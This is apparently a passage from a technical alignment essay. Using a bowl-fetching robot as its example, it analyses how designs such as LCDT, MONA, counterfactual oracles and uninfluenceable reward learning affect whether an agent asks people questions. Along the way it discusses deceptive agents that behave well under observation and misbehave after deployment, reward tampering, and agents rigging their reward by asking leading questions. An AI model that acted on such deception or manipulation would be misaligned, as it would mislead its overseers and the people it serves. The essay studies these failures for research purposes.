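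Suppose the person's choice of bowl counts as a decision, and the robot's prior probability of praising the blue bowl is 10%. The robot then puts the probability that the person chooses blue at 0.9 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.63, and uses that figure whether or not it praises anything. Bringing the blue bowl scores −1.1, so the robot does nothing. If the prior were 50%, the probability of the person choosing blue would be 0.75, and bringing the blue bowl would score 2.5. The post argues that the prior makes no difference in its test problems, but a co-author admits in the comments that he doesn't know where the prior should come from when it does matter.

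The purpose is to catch a system that behaves well only while people are watching. In one of the post's test problems, misbehaving in training earns 1 and ends the run, while misbehaving after deployment earns 4. The agent can't tell which situation it is in. An ordinary agent may have reason to behave well for now and misbehave later. An LCDT agent assumes its actions can't change how its overseer reacts, so it sees no benefit in pretending to behave well. It misbehaves immediately, where people can see and correct it.

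Joe Collman objected in the comments that the altered model makes no sense. Suppose a person is flying a kite and the agent considers burning it. The agent must keep predicting the person's actions as if its choice didn't affect them, so it could be 99% sure that the kite is gone and 80% sure that the person is still flying it. Holtman pictures the person holding a string with nothing on the end. Nearly everything an agent does changes what somebody else can do next, so Collman concluded that a consistent LCDT agent would have to believe that its actions have almost no effects.

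Evan Hubinger, who wrote the post with Adam Shimi, accepted the incoherence and asked what harm it would do. The agent learns from an accurate model and makes the cuts only when choosing an action, so they don't make its knowledge of the world less accurate. Shimi added that they wanted an agent with no motive to change people. Collman replied that such an agent would accept any amount of harm to people in exchange for a tiny gain elsewhere, and might delete itself to free up disk space. Hubinger said this was fine, because the agent would do it in training and the designers would notice. LCDT was supposed to make an agent honest about its faults, which someone else would then have to fix.

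That is a coherent defence of LCDT as a tool for exposing bad behaviour, but it gives up on using LCDT to run a household robot. Even the narrower use has problems. Hubinger hoped that an LCDT agent could safely simulate an idealised person who consults simulated copies of people. Collman pointed out that the simulation would contain things that count as agents, which the LCDT agent would then not adjust, and Hubinger granted that this was a real concern. The method also depends on labelling people as agents. If the model represents a person only as a set of mechanical parts, LCDT does not cut the causal links to that person. LCDT also doesn't stop an agent from rewiring the buttons, even if the agent can't influence which one someone presses.

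### Limiting how far ahead the agent looks

The LCDT post rejects a simpler form of short-sightedness, giving the agent a fixed time horizon, because the agent is incompetent if the horizon is too short and may deceive if it is too long. *MONA* (2025), short for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval", returns to the idea and tries to fix the incompetence. Training rewards each action only for its own step, but part of that reward is an approval score that can take the longer term into account.

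The paper proves which incentives remain, using the same chain-of-arrows test as the work on recommenders. An ordinary reinforcement learning agent can have an incentive to control every state and reward that follows its action. A *MONA* agent can have an incentive to control only the next state and the ordinary reward and approval for that step. So it has no reason to make someone more receptive today for a benefit next week. But it still gains from impressing the approver immediately. Because asking a question has an immediate downside and a later benefit, the agent will ask only if the approver gives it credit for asking.

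### Protecting the source of the reward

Several older designs protect the agent's source of information about its goal. Farquhar and colleagues show that each design amounts to a particular choice of delicate state and baseline.

**Uninfluenceable reward learning** holds fixed the result of the agent's learning about its goal. An agent that learns its reward function while acting can score higher by influencing what it learns, so that it ends up with a goal that is easy to meet. A 2020 proposal by Armstrong and colleagues bases the reward function on what would have happened if the agent had not acted. Armstrong notes that his formula describes essentially the same agent, with b as the weight on each candidate reward function. In the bowl example, those weights would stay at 0.6 for "blue is right" and 0.4 for "white is right", however much the robot praised the blue bowl.

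**Counterfactual reward** scores an agent using the reward function that would have existed under a baseline policy, so the agent gains nothing by altering the real one. Everitt and colleagues proposed it to prevent reward tampering, in which an agent alters the mechanism that computes its reward. The proposal assumes that the reward function has no direct effect on the rest of the world. This is reasonable for a file on a server, but it fails when the reward function is a person's opinion, because people act on their opinions.

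**Decoupled approval** asks for feedback on a different action from the one the agent takes. The robot might bring the blue bowl while the person rates another action drawn from the same policy, such as bringing the white one. If bringing the blue bowl corrupts the person's rating, that rating still applies to the white bowl, so the robot gets no special credit for the action that corrupted it. The method always chooses the rated action independently of the action taken, and its baseline is a second draw from the agent's own policy. The drawback is that people have to judge actions they haven't seen carried out.

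**A frozen preference model** represents what the person wanted at some earlier time and is not updated afterwards. The redesigned recommender of Everitt and colleagues works this way. In a related design, an agent judges future states by its current reward function, so it gains nothing by changing that function later. The preference model has to be good before anyone freezes it. Holtman doubts that a recommender could build a good one from a single user's clicks, since the earlier clicks have already shaped the later ones. Learning from only one post per user would avoid this but would discard most of the data.

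## Whether a question keeps any value when answers are held fixed

Suppose the designer of the bowl robot applies one of these cuts to what the person says. The cut makes asking worthless to the robot, so the robot doesn't ask. This is easy to confuse with the claim that the answer has no defined value when the robot decides whether to ask, which is harmless and true of every agent, including one that asks excellent questions.

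### Why nobody can see the answer before deciding to ask

Heckerman and Shachter explain in *A Decision-Based View of Causality* (1994) that an analyst can't always calculate the value of information. Before making a decision, a person can in principle observe any variable that is unresponsive to it, and no others. The 1994 paper calls these variables the decision's "fixed set". Heckerman and Shachter adopted the term "unresponsive" a year later, in *Decision-Theoretic Foundations for Causal Reasoning*.

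Decision analysts check whether a variable is well defined by imagining a clairvoyant who can see the past, present and future. The clairvoyant can say at once which bowl the person wants, but to predict what the person will say, the clairvoyant first has to know whether the robot will ask. If the clairvoyant predicted "blue" and the robot then kept quiet, the person would say nothing and the prediction would be false.

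*A Complete Criterion for Value of Information in Soluble Influence Diagrams* (van Merwijk, Carey and Everitt, 2022) defines value of information only for variables that the decision does not affect. The decision whether to ask affects the answer, so the value of learning the answer before making that decision is undefined rather than zero.

The value of information depends on both the variable observed and the decision it informs. In *Efficient Value of Information Computation*, Shachter (2013) considers observing the same uncertain variable before each of three successive decisions. Observing it just before the last decision has no value because the decision maker has already seen something else that makes it redundant.

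The person's answer depends on whether the robot asks, but not on which bowl the robot later picks. An ordinary robot can therefore calculate how much the answer would help it choose a bowl, without knowing the answer beforehand. This value is the 7 calculated earlier. Because asking produces the answer, the robot counts the 7 in favor of asking, subtracts the penalty of 1, and asks.

Heckerman and Shachter also describe a way to get a defined value for the earlier decision. They treat the answer as fully determined by the robot's request and the person's response function. Asking doesn't change the response function, so the clairvoyant can reveal it in advance. A robot that already knew what the person would say if asked could skip the question and earn 7 instead of 6. That knowledge is worth 1, the amount the robot saves by not asking. But the designer has to supply many more probabilities.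 With three possible answers ("blue", "white" and silence) and three possible requests, there are 3³ = 27 response functions, although reasonable independence assumptions often reduce the work.

### Why only the cost remains

Let w be the person's wish, y the answer and c the cost of asking. Let u(w, b) be the payoff of choice b before that cost, and let π be a rule for choosing a bowl after hearing the answer. Holding the answer fixed means that the scoring model uses one joint distribution, Q(w, y), whether or not the robot asks. The scores are then

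not asking: max over π of Σ Q(w, y) × u(w, π(y)),

asking: max over π of Σ Q(w, y) × u(w, π(y)) − c.

Both sums run over the same wishes and answers with the same weights, so the same rule is best in both cases and asking scores exactly c less than not asking. This holds however informative the answer is and however unsure the robot is. If every bowl payoff were a million times larger, asking would still score 1 less. If c were zero, the robot would be indifferent between asking and not asking.

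The proof assumes that asking has no effect on the wish, the available bowls or any part of the payoff except the cost. It also requires the distribution of answers to stay the same for each wish, because matching overall frequencies aren't enough. Heckerman and Shachter give the example of a bet on a fair coin, where the chance of winning is one half whether someone bets on heads or tails, yet the choice determines who wins any particular toss. Suppose that whenever the robot doesn't ask, it hears a parrot that says "blue" 58% of the time and "white" 42% of the time at random. The robot then hears each word equally often whether it asks or not. But the parrot's words have nothing to do with the wish, so asking the person is still worth 7 before its cost.

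If the baseline is silence, the robot assumes it will hear nothing no matter what it does. Its best choice is then to leave both bowls where they are, so asking scores −1 and not asking scores 0.

If the baseline is to ask the neutral question, the robot assumes that it will hear a reply whether or not it asks. Asking scores 6 and not asking scores 7, so the robot doesn't ask and waits for a reply that never comes.

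The robot's next action depends on a part of its plan that the objective left open. Because the scoring model gives silence a probability of zero, the rules "bring the blue bowl unless the person says white" and "bring the white bowl unless the person says blue" both score 7. In the real kitchen, where the person says nothing, they earn −2 and −8 respectively. A robot that happened to do nothing after silence would earn 0.

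A baseline that asks half the time gives scores of 2.5 for asking and 3.5 for not asking. Changing the baseline moves both scores together, so the designer can't make the question worthwhile by choosing a better baseline.

### The same result in three designs

The proof applies to a path-specific objective when the designer classes the answer as delicate. The formal objective of Farquhar and colleagues differs from the score U(a, Z_ā) by a constant. That constant is the same whether or not the agent asks, so it cancels in the comparison and leaves only the cost of asking. However, their method does not require a designer to treat answers as delicate.

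To apply the counterfactual oracle's reward to the bowls, suppose that nobody reads the robot's messages in 1% of episodes. In those episodes, an automatic system checks the chosen bowl against a card on which the person wrote their wish. The reward is zero in all other episodes. Asking a question in a rewarded episode reduces the reward by 1 and gets no reply, so asking lowers the expected reward by 0.01. Armstrong and O'Rourke restrict their oracle to questions that people have "carefully and fully specified" in advance, so people do all the clarifying before the oracle starts.

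*Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019) draws this design as two copies of the world, one where people read the oracle's answer and one where nobody does. The reward depends only on the copy without readers, where no one can reply to a question. Holtman describes a variant in *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) in which the erasures happen only in the agent's planning model. Real people can read every answer, but the agent still plans as though nobody will read its question.

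A designer could let someone read the robot's questions in the rewarded episodes but not its final answers. This would restore the robot's reason to ask, but it would also let the robot get more reward by wording its questions to sway the reader.

Armstrong and O'Rourke's other design, the low-bandwidth oracle, limits the messages instead of ignoring their effects. The oracle picks a message from a short list its designers consider safe, people read it, and the reward depends on what happens next. If the list included "Which bowl do you mean?" and the episode continued until the robot delivered a bowl, the question could keep its value. But Armstrong and O'Rourke make each reward cover only the next output, because several harmless messages might do harm together. A question's benefit comes with a later output, so the reward for asking it doesn't include that benefit.

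In LCDT, the robot assumes that asking can't affect the person's answer, because the answer is another agent's decision. It also assumes that asking can't affect its own later choice of bowl. Suppose its prior gives asking a probability of one half, and it expects to act on any answer and otherwise do nothing. In a comment on *LCDT, A Myopic Decision Theory*, Holtman noted that the definition leaves open how much the prior can take into account. If the expected choice of bowl still tracks the person's wish, asking scores 2.5 and not asking scores 3.5. If the model draws the bowl independently of the wish, asking scores −3.26 and not asking scores −2.26. Not asking scores 1 higher on both readings, and it would with any other prior.

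One of Hubinger and Shimi's test problems shows the same result for answering a person. An agent chooses between two outputs, and a person approves the right one. Because LCDT cuts the link to the person, the agent is indifferent between the outputs, even if it knows which is right. Neither output carries a penalty of its own, so the proof predicts a tie.

### Looking for the answer without asking

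The robot might not need to ask. Suppose a note on the counter identifies the right bowl 90% of the time, whichever bowl the person wants, and walking over to read it reduces the robot's reward by 1. For an ordinary robot, reading the note is worth 6, the same as asking. Reading the note influences nobody, so an agent that ignores its influence on people might seem free to do it.

An LCDT agent has no reason to read it either. Hubinger and Shimi don't draw this conclusion, but it follows from their definition:

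1. The robot's later choice of bowl is a decision, and LCDT treats the agent's own later decisions as independent of its present one.
2. Reading the note doesn't change the bowls or the wish, so it can help only by changing which bowl the robot picks.
3. LCDT cuts the arrow from what the robot has read to its choice of bowl, so the scoring model gives that choice the same distribution whether or not the robot reads the note.
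4. Reading therefore differs from not reading only by its cost.

The prior doesn't help here. A robot that was certain it would read the note and choose well would score reading at 6 and not reading at 7, because it would assume it would choose well either way.

In the comments on the post, one reader worried that an agent that expected to do nothing later wouldn't gather background knowledge, and that one that expected to carry on as usual would return to long-term planning. The second worry is right about physical preparation. Hubinger and Shimi give the example of an agent that starts building a factory because it expects its later self to continue the work. Likewise, if the bowl robot expects to reach into a cupboard later, it has a reason to open the door now. But reading a note changes only what the later self knows, and LCDT removes that effect. So an LCDT agent can have a reason to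 prepare for a task but no reason to find out what the task is.

The agent can still learn from what it happens to see. A robot that passed the note on its way to the cupboard could read it and bring the right bowl.

An ordinary agent has to weigh searching against asking. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) models an agent that can keep searching after it asks and withdraw the question if the search succeeds. Allowing withdrawal can't raise the total cost of the best plan. In some cases it changes the best first move from searching to asking, so the person receives more questions even though the total cost falls. An LCDT agent doesn't face this choice, because it scores both searching and asking as costs with no benefit.

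The table compares the designs when the robot can ask, read the note or do neither. The LCDT row uses a prior of one half on asking and none on reading, and assumes that the later choice still tracks the wish.

| Design | Ask | Read the note | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary objective | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| Path-specific objective, silence as baseline | −1 | 6 | 0 |
| Path-specific objective, asking as baseline | 6 | 6.9 | 7 |
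| Counterfactual oracle's reward, per rewarded episode | −1 | 6 | 0 |
| LCDT | 2.5 | 2.5 | 3.5 |

The path-specific robot reads the note when the baseline is silence, so it loses little by refusing to ask. When the baseline is asking, it gets neither the reply nor the note, because it doesn't ask and leaves the note unread. It already expects a reply, and a second source with independent errors would raise its expected payoff only from 7 to 7.9, which is less than the 1 it would lose by reading the note.

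### When questions can still pay

A question can keep its value if it has an effect that the designer didn't hold fixed. Suppose the designer holds only the spoken answer fixed, but people who hear the question glance at the bowl they want, and the robot's camera sees them do it. If the glance is right 90% of the time, asking scores 6 again. The robot also has a reason to influence where people look, perhaps by rattling one of the bowls as it speaks.

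A direct reward for asking also still counts when answers are held fixed. If the designer gives the robot a reward of 2 for a question, asking scores 1 with silence as the baseline, and not asking scores 0. But the robot would get the same reward for asking "Soup or cereal?", and if the designer rewarded every question, it would gain by asking the same one ten times.

Rewarding only useful questions works if the designer can judge them without seeing the reply. Trinh and colleagues' reward of 0.3 for uncovering a missing fact depends on what the simulated person says, so an agent that held replies fixed at silence would not expect to earn it. Vijayvargiya and colleagues score the text of the questions, so their reward would still favour good questions over bad ones if replies were held fixed.

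The robot can also use an answer that it didn't request. Suppose the person calls out "The blue one, please" before the robot has done anything. None of these designs makes the robot ignore words already spoken when it chooses a bowl. If those words are as reliable as a reply, the robot brings the blue bowl, much as Farquhar and colleagues' agent took the short way once the person was already in the river.

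Relying on volunteered answers is a poor substitute for asking. If people speak up 30% of the time, the robot earns 0.3 × 7 = 2.1 on average, while an ordinary robot can earn 6 by asking. A robot that sometimes acts at random will ask by accident and make good use of the reply. Someone reading its logs could then find that questions increase its reward, even though its objective values them at −1. So we can't conclude that an agent will ask for answers just because it uses them well.

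Van Merwijk and colleagues apply their method to a related case, in which a person suggests an action to an AI system before each of its moves. They confirm that the suggestions can have positive value, because the system can learn from them what the person wants. But the system receives the suggestions without asking, so a designer can't infer from this result whether it would ever request one.

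### A test that needs only the arrows

Calculating that the answer is worth 7 took probabilities and payoffs. A designer who has only a causal diagram can still check whether an observation could be worth anything. Researchers already had a complete test for diagrams with one decision, but an agent that asks and then acts makes at least two. Van Merwijk and colleagues proved that an existing test is complete for many diagrams with several decisions. It works as follows:

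1. Pick an information link, such as the one from Answer to Bowl.
2. Check whether the variable could tell the agent anything about the payoffs which that decision affects, beyond what the agent's other information already tells it. If it couldn't, delete the link.
3. Repeat until there is nothing left to delete, because removing one link can make another redundant. The order of deletion doesn't affect the result.

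Nilsson and Lauritzen proved in 2000 that if the link is gone at the end, the observation is worthless for that decision whatever the probabilities and payoffs. Van Merwijk and colleagues added the converse for observed chance variables, that if the link remains, some probabilities and payoffs make the observation valuable.

The converse is hard to prove because a later decision can make an earlier observation unnecessary. If the agent earns a point when its final choice matches a random bit, for example, it doesn't need to observe the bit before an earlier decision, because the final decision can match the bit on its own. Van Merwijk and colleagues therefore construct a different payoff. The early decision determines which of two hidden bits the agent will see later, and the agent must then report the position and value of one of them. It earns one point if the value is right and another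 if the position matches the original random bit. It can be sure of both points only if it sees the original bit before the early decision. Similarly, an agent may need some information before it can choose the right question.

In the bowl diagram, the link from Answer to Bowl survives the test because the wish affects both the answer and the payoff. It still survives after the designer removes the arrow from Request to Answer, which makes asking worthless. The test can't detect this because it checks only whether the answer could be useful to a robot that hears it.

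A designer also needs to check that a chain of arrows leads from Request to Answer, because the answer can give the robot a reason to ask only if both that chain and the link from Answer to Bowl are intact. Holding the answer fixed breaks the chain. LCDT breaks the chain and also removes the link into the later choice, so reading the note loses its value too. A question that passes both checks may still not be worth asking. If the person's answers were right only 60% of the time, the diagram would be the same, but the question would be worth 0.4, less than its cost.

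The test applies to "soluble" diagrams, in which the agent can find the best rule for each decision without knowing which rules it followed earlier. This condition holds whenever the agent remembers all its past decisions and observations. The proof doesn't cover the value of remembering a past decision, such as whether the robot asked, because an agent that plans that decision in advance may not need to remember it.

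Agents that forget important observations are harder to analyse. In *Toward a Complete Criterion for Value of Information in Insoluble Decision Problems*, Carey, Lee and Evans (2024) study a proposed test for such agents and prove that some of its conditions are necessary for ruling out value. It is not yet known whether the others are. Van Merwijk and colleagues have a test for agents that do remember, which they have added to pycid, an open-source library for influence diagrams.

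## Restoring the value of a question by holding wishes fixed instead of answers

If the designer holds the person's answer fixed, asking and staying silent differ only by the penalty of 1, so the robot never asks. But the designer was worried about praise that changes which bowl the person wants. To prevent that without making the robot ignore what the person says, the designer can hold the wish fixed and let the answer depend on the question. This requires a scoring model that separates what the robot controls about an answer from what it doesn't.

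### Howard canonical form

Ronald Howard developed a way to make this separation by redrawing influence diagrams. He wanted to calculate the value of information about a variable even when a decision affects it. In Howard canonical form, as Heckerman and Shachter define it, every chance variable that a decision can affect is a deterministic function of other variables, so all the uncertainty lies in variables that no decision can affect.

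The bowl diagram takes four steps to convert.

1. Sort the chance variables. The request can't affect Wish, but it can affect Answer.
2. Add a chance node for the response function, the person's list of replies to every possible request.
3. Draw arrows into Answer from Request and the response function, and remove the one from Wish. Finding the answer is now a matter of looking up the request in the list.
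4. Draw an arrow from Wish to the response function, because people who want different bowls tend to have different lists. Estimate how likely each list is for each wish.

Because no request alters the response function, its value of information is defined.

Heckerman and Shachter's example is smoking. Whether someone gets lung cancer may depend on whether they smoke, but how their lungs would react to smoke does not. A test of the lung tissue could reveal something about that reaction before the person decides whether to smoke. A robot can likewise learn about a person's response function before asking anything, perhaps from earlier conversations in which the person agreed with every suggestion.

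Asking a question reveals one entry in the list. As Heckerman and Shachter point out, someone who quits smoking never finds out what would have happened had they continued. Likewise, a robot that asks one question doesn't find out how the person would have replied to another. It can ask the other question next, but answering the first may change the person's reply to the second.

### Scoring a question against a fixed wish

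Suppose the designer cuts any link from the robot's request to the wish, with silence as the baseline, and leaves the link from the request to the answer. The score of a request q is then

max over π of Σ Q(w) × P(y | w, q) × u(w, π(y)) − c(q).

Here Q(w) is the probability of wish w if the robot stays silent, and P(y | w, q) is the probability that someone with that wish gives answer y to request q. As before, u is the payoff, π is a rule for choosing a bowl after the answer, and c is the cost of asking. This is Armstrong's formula, with the wish as the variable the robot must not manipulate to raise its payoff. The request q now affects the probability of each answer as well as the cost, whereas it appeared only in the cost when the designer held answers fixed.

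The neutral question scores 6 again and doing nothing scores 0, so the robot asks. Praising the blue bowl and bringing it still scores −2, because praise doesn't change Q(w).

A robot scored on people's original wishes even has a reason not to praise the blue bowl before asking, because praise makes their answers worse evidence of those wishes. In the earlier example, praise raised the share of people who want blue from 60% to 90%, so it changed the minds of three-quarters of those who had wanted white. If the robot then asks the neutral question, 70% of the people who originally wanted white say "blue". Neither answer now justifies bringing a bowl, and the question's value before subtracting the penalty for asking falls from 7 to 0.

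A leading question also makes the answer weaker evidence of what the person wants. Suppose the robot asks, "The blue one, right?" Of the people who want blue, 95% say "yes", and so do 50% of those who want white. Bringing blue after "yes" contributes 0.57 × 10 − 0.20 × 20 = 1.7 to the expected payoff, and bringing white after "no" contributes 0.20 × 10 − 0.03 × 20 = 1.4. The leading question is therefore worth 3.1 before the deduction for asking.

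| What the robot learns before it picks a bowl | Value before any cost |
|---|---|
| Which bowl the person wants | 10 |
| The person's replies to both questions | 7.13 |
| The reply to "Which bowl do you mean?" | 7 |
| The reply to "The blue one, right?" | 3.1 |

The 7.13 figure is calculated by assuming that the two replies are independent among people with the same wish. Under that assumption, a robot that has asked the neutral question would gain only 0.13 from also asking the leading one.

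### What has to be true for this to work

Asking a question must not change what the human wishes for. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues prove that the value of information is never negative before costs, but only for questions that don't change the available actions or their payoffs. This excludes requests for permission and physical help.

The robot must also know how answers relate to wishes. In *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026), how the robot updates its beliefs after a human action depends on the human's whole policy, meaning what that person would do given each possible goal. The robot learns nothing from a "yes" if the person would say "yes" whatever their goal. A robot that assumed every "yes" was 90% reliable would value the leading question at 7, the same as the neutral one, and have no reason to avoid it.

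A robot with a good model of people's answers may have a reason to improve those answers. In an earlier example, three-quarters of the people who wanted the white bowl said "blue" because they thought the robot couldn't reach the white one. If the robot knows this, it values the neutral question at 0 before subtracting the cost of asking. If it first says "I can reach both" and people believe it, the value returns to the full 7. If the designer held the whole response function fixed, the robot would get no credit for this reassurance, because it changes how people reply. Holding only the wish fixed permits more influence over answers, some of which is useful.

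Shachter and Heckerman's "value of control" can measure this. It is the most a decision maker should pay a hypothetical wizard to set an uncertain variable as well as possible, given what it depends on. If the wizard controlled how people answer the neutral question, a robot scored on the wish would ask for perfectly accurate answers. The robot's expected payoff before the cost of asking would rise from 7 to 10, so the wizard's help would be worth 3.

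All of this depends on one more condition, that the reward depends on the wish and not on the answer.

### When the reward depends on the answer

A designer can record what people say much more easily than what they want. Suppose the agent gets a reward of 10 for bringing whichever bowl the person names, plus 1 if that bowl is blue, perhaps because blue is easier to fetch. The person names the blue bowl by answering "yes" to the leading question and the white one by answering "no".

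| | Neutral question | Leading question |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the person names the blue bowl | 58% | 77% |
| Robot's reward for obeying, before the cost of asking | 10.58 | 10.77 |
| Payoff based on what the person wants, before the cost | 7 | 3.1 |

The robot now asks the leading question, which gains it 0.19 but lowers the payoff based on the person's wish by 3.9. A smaller bonus wouldn't help, because obeying earns 10 after either question, so any bonus for blue favours the question that gets more people to say "blue". With no bonus, the robot would be indifferent between the two questions. With the bonus, it would ask the wizard to make everyone say "blue", for a reward of 11.

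### Riggable and uninfluenceable learning

*Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) gives general definitions for this problem in agents that learn their reward function while trying to maximise it. A learning process is a rule that assigns a probability to each candidate reward function based on everything the agent has done and observed. For the bowls, the candidates are "blue is right" and "white is right", and one possible rule is that whatever the person says is right.

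A learning process is riggable if the agent's policy can change the reward function the agent expects to end up with, and unriggable otherwise. If the robot treats whatever the person says as right, the process is riggable, since the expected weight on blue is 0.58 after the neutral question and 0.77 after the leading one. The expected weight is 0.6 after either question if the robot treats answers as evidence about a fixed wish.

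Being uninfluenceable is a stronger property. The environment alone must determine how likely each reward function is, so that the agent's observations only help it work out which environment it is in. In symbols,

P(R | h) = Σ P(R | μ) × P(μ | h),

where R is a reward function, h is the complete history of actions and observations, and the sum runs over the possible environments μ. An uninfluenceable process is always unriggable, but an unriggable one may still be influenceable.

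The parrot from the previous section shows why the difference matters. It says "blue" at random 58% of the time, the same rate as people who answer the neutral question. If the right bowl is defined as whichever one the robot hears named, listening to the parrot and asking the person give the same expected weights, so the robot can't rig the process by choosing between them. But it can still choose which speaker sets its goal, and listening to the parrot carries no penalty. Obeying the parrot has an expected payoff of −4.52, measured against what the person wants.

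Armstrong and colleagues' main example is a child who asks a parent whether to become a banker or a doctor, and treats the first answer as final. They modeled this as a small grid in which money is worth 10 to a banker and a stethoscope is worth 1 to a doctor. Each move subtracts 0.1, and the father is nearer than the mother. An agent that asks nobody gives each career a weight of one half. For comparison, a "counterfactual" agent assumes the right career is whatever the mother would say if asked. The researchers scored both agents by treating her answer as correct.

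| What the parents would say | What the ordinary agent does | Reward it expects | Reward by the mother's word | Counterfactual agent's reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mother "banker", father "doctor" | Asks the mother, then takes the money | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both "doctor" | Asks nobody and takes the money | 4.9 | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| All four combinations equally likely | Asks the father and obeys | 5.2 | 2.45 | 5.0 |
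| Both the same, either equally likely | Asks the father and obeys | 5.2 | 5.2 | 5.2 |

The first two cases are riggable, and they distort the agent's decision to ask in opposite ways. In the first, the agent already knows that the mother will say "banker", but it makes the trip because banking becomes its goal only if it hears her say so. The trip reduces its reward whichever career is right. Armstrong and colleagues prove that the best policy under an unriggable process never accepts such a certain loss. In the second case, the agent knows that either parent would say "doctor", so it avoids asking and keeps half its weight on the more lucrative career. An objective that follows people's answers can therefore lead an agent to ask pointless questions or refuse to ask, even though nobody told it to ignore its influence.

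The third case is unriggable but influenceable. The agent asks the father because he is closer, and half the time he disagrees with the mother. Armstrong and colleagues prove that, given a large enough set of possible environments, any unriggable process leads to the same behaviour as some uninfluenceable one. This offers limited reassurance, because the uninfluenceable process can use a reward function that nobody asked for. In their version for the third case, when both parents would say "banker", the reward function is one and a half times the banker's reward minus half the doctor's.

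### Making the goal a fact that the agent can discover

The counterfactual agent uses the repair described earlier: its goal is whatever it would have learned by following a default policy. This repair works for any learning process. Armstrong and colleagues illustrate it with an agent told to maximise the reward that someone will write in an envelope in an hour. That agent can write its own reward. If the instruction instead refers to what someone would have written had the agent never been switched on, the agent learns nothing about its goal by writing its own message.

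In the bowl example, the default has to include a question. If the default is silence, nobody ever names a bowl, the weights stay at 0.6 and 0.4, and asking is worthless again. Suppose the goal is to bring the bowl the person would have named in reply to the neutral question, with the same reward of 10 plus 1 for blue. If replies to the two questions are independent among people with the same wish, the scores after subtracting the penalty for asking are as follows.

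| What the robot does | Score |
|---|---|
| Asks the neutral question and obeys | 9.58 |
| Asks the leading question and obeys | 6.69 |
| Brings the blue bowl without asking | 6.38 |

The robot no longer gains from asking a leading question, because the answer is poor evidence of what the person would have said to the neutral one. In the path-specific design with asking as its baseline, the robot assumed it would hear a reply whether or not it asked, whereas here the default fixes only the goal, and the robot has to ask to learn what it is. The robot still follows a stated answer, even if it is a slip of the tongue, so the repair is only as good as the default question.

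Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge that this approach has limits. A learning process that people can modify while the agent is running will almost certainly be riggable, so the designers have to make many decisions in advance. They may also have to define terms such as "asking" and "parent" precisely enough for a machine.

### Assistance games

In an assistance game, a person and an assistant share one reward function, and the person's wish is fixed from the start. In *AssistanceZero* (2025), the function's parameters are drawn at random at the beginning of the game, and only the person can see them. In the bowls example, the hidden parameter is which bowl the person wants. The reward depends on that parameter and not on what the person says about it, so the leading question scores 2.1 after its cost and the neutral one scores 6. REVOIR, the question-asking method of Nguyen-Hien and colleagues,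 treats a user's intent the same way.

People's preferences can still change under this assumption. Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026), in *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games*, let the preference change in every round, as long as the whole sequence is fixed before play begins. They measure regret, the gap between the players' reward and what the best fixed pair of strategies would have earned in hindsight. Their algorithms guarantee that the average reward per round eventually reaches at least about 63% of that best score, or comes arbitrarily close to it.

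The guarantee fails if the preferences can depend on the players' earlier moves. Suppose there are three possible preferences, the person has only two signals, and the assistant scores a point for naming the right preference. In hindsight, some pair of strategies would have succeeded in at least two-thirds of the rounds. But an adversary who sees the history can always choose a preference that the players will communicate successfully at most half the time. On average, they therefore score at least one-sixth of a point per round less than the best pair of strategies, however long they play. As the number of preferences grows, with always one fewer signal than preferences, the best success rate in hindsight approaches 100% while the players' rate remains at half.

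That is a worst case. Someone whose tastes shift a little when a robot asks about them isn't trying to defeat communication. The proof shows that the guarantee needs a preference that doesn't react to the interaction, but not how much an ordinary reaction would matter.

### Preferences that form only when someone asks

*Constructive Alignment* (2026) argues that the assumption is wrong about people, who construct preferences through interaction as well as revealing them. When a system asks someone what they want, it therefore helps to produce the preference it is supposed to satisfy. If success means satisfying expressed preferences, we can't distinguish a system that respects people's choices from one that gets their agreement by shaping what they want.

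This objection adds an arrow from Request to Wish in the bowl diagram. The clairvoyant now needs to know whether the robot will ask before saying which bowl the person wants. There may also be no wish to hold fixed, since the person may not have one if the robot stays silent.

Sometimes the agent should not ask. If the person has no view and would be happy with either bowl, bringing one earns 10. Suppose the neutral question makes the person choose, and the answer is then wrong the usual 10% of the time. Asking now has an expected payoff of 6 and introduces a chance of error that wasn't there before. Choosing without asking works for bowls, but a doctor can't pick a treatment at random because the patient hasn't thought about it yet.

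In other cases the preference exists but the person hasn't discovered it. In *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit*, Chan, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2019) study a person who repeatedly chooses among options with unknown rewards and learns what each is worth by trying it. A robot assistant sees the choices but not the rewards. The reward function is fixed, so it can still serve as the robot's target, but the robot has to model how the person learns as well as how the person answers. Chan and colleagues found that people who do better on their own don't necessarily do better with help, because someone who does worse alone may make choices that reveal more about the rewards to the robot.

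A related proposal is to aim for what people would want if they were better informed. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) accepts this as a partial solution. The proposal handles someone who changes their mind because they learn a fact, such as that the white bowl has a crack. It doesn't cover how to help someone whose values change through drift, deliberate choice or a transformative experience. Using that person's current preferences instead risks manipulating the person.

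The designer can also apply Howard's method to the wish. A preference function would list what the person comes to want after each possible request, and no request alters that list. The scoring model is well defined again, but the designer has to choose which entry counts. Suppose that, among people with no prior view, 60% settle on blue after the neutral question and 90% after the leading one. If the objective counts whatever they end up wanting, the robot can satisfy everyone either way, so any small advantage in fetching the blue bowl gives it a reason to ask the leading question. If the objective counts what they would have wanted after the neutral question, the robot gains nothing by leading them. But the designer must then decide which question lets people make up their own minds. That may be easy for bowls but very hard for a question about medical treatment, where any order of options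 or description of the risks may affect the choice.

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) suggests that this problem may have no simple solution. It models preference change explicitly and compares eight definitions of what an aligned system should aim for. Each one either tends to permit influence that people wouldn't want or makes the system too cautious. The objection therefore doesn't undermine the design for questions about what people already want or could discover, which covers most requests, such as "Which bowl do you mean?" If the question itself creates the preference, the designer has to justify asking it as well as justify the objective.

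## Requests for permission and physical help

Permission and physical help don't exist until someone gives them, unlike an answer about the bowls. A robot can need either one even when it has nothing left to learn, but an objective that holds people's wishes fixed then gives it no reason to ask.

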